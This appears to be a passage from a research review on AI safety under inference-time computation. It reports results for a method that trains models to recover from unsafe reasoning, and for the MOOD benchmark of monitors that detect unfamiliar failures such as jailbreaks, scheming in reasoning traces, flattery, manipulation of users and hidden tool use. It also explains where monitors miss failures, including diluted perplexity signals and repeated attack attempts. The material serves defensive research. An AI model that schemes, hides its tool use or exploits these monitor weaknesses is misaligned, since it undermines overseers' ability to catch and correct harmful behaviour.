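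The researchers trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with RECAP, an earlier method that starts from a fixed set of unsafe beginnings. The table shows the share of safe responses on Fortress, a collection of adversarial requests, none of which were used in training.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Fixed unsafe beginnings | The model's own unsafe beginnings |
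|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.0% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |

With the method, all three models still answered at least 96 percent of harmless requests on an over-refusal test, and none lost accuracy on contest mathematics. These results are better than those of most defences in Ri and colleagues' comparison, though that comparison used harder harmless prompts.

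The trained models also recovered at fairly steady rates however long the unsafe beginning was. They did much worse when the beginning drifted towards harm gradually. In a test of such traces, the distilled Qwen model gave a safe response 23.5 percent of the time and the distilled Llama model 37 percent. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did so at most 3 percent of the time. Most responses were still unsafe, probably because a model has to notice a problem before it can correct it.

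Recovery protects the final answer but leaves the unsafe text in a visible trace. Repeated attempts could also raise the failure rate. The distilled Qwen model still failed on 17.6 percent of single attempts on Fortress, and its ASR@10 could be anywhere from about 18 to 86 percent, depending on how those failures are spread across the requests.

### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

A monitor can in principle catch a harmful answer whatever caused it, but monitors also learn from examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors recognise kinds of failure absent from their training. Commercial monitors have been trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a kind of failure new to them, so the researchers trained their own on a deliberately narrow set and tested them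 on seven other kinds of failure. They call the benchmark MOOD.

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the words hard to predict. The other fits a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the guard model's hidden states on safe conversations. It then measures how far a new hidden state h lies from that distribution:

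distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where familiar conversations vary little. The system adds a weighted detector score to the guard model's score and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. In the main tests, 1 percent of familiar safe conversations triggered a false alarm at this threshold. These are the shares of failures caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

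| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming in the reasoning trace | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The published averages, 38.8 percent without the detectors and 45.7 percent with them, also include a set of familiar failures. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the averages are about 31 and 39 percent. On unfamiliar failures, the improvement is therefore slightly larger than in the published averages, but the monitors are weaker.

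Adding the detectors helped more than using a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination of detectors and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Training on more kinds of failure helped less reliably. When the researchers trained a guard model on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the remaining one, the variety clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but mostly not with the others.

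The drawback is false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with both detectors flagged 97.8 percent. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the distance detector's data cut its false alarm rate from 98.4 to 7.6 percent without reducing the share of failures it caught. Developers can therefore fix such a problem quickly once they notice it.

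More computation would make these monitors less effective in two ways. The perplexity detector averages over the whole conversation, and the researchers found that this dilutes the signal when only a few words are unusual, as in false claims about tools. A long reasoning trace would presumably dilute it further. An attacker can also get past a monitor by trying repeatedly. If the monitor has a 70 percent chance of catching each successful jailbreak, independently of the others, the attacker needs on average 3.3 times as many attempts as without it. With the guard model alone, the figure is 1.9.

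### Inference budgets in these tests

Few of these experiments varied the amount of computation at inference, and those that did rarely measured safety at the same time.

| Method | Effect it addresses | Budgets tested | Safety measured across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfAlign | Selection and exposure | N = 2, 4 and 32 for helpfulness | No, main harmlessness result at N = 4 |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Selection | N = 1 to 512 | No, accuracy only |
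| Selection by difference from the original model | Selection | N = 8 | No |
| Deliberative alignment | Trajectory | Several effort levels in o1 models | Yes, without a comparison model |
| Align3 | Trajectory | One three-step procedure | No |
| Restated safety examples | Trajectory, through training data | One answer, up to 5,000 tokens | No |
| Self-ReSET | Trajectory | Unsafe beginnings of several lengths | Partly |
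| MOOD monitors | Any | One response per conversation | No |

The entry for deliberative alignment refers to Zaremba and colleagues' experiments because OpenAI used the method on its o-series models. More reasoning usually made those models harder to attack. But the experiments did not include the same models without deliberative alignment, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from the method.

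Testing with only one number of answers per request can make two different remedies look equal. One may make failures rarer on every request, while another eliminates them on most requests and changes nothing on the rest. Even if the average failure rate is the same, many more requests will produce a harmful answer under the first remedy as more answers are drawn. Drawing 100 answers to each of a few hundred requests, before and after applying a remedy, would show which kind of remedy it is.
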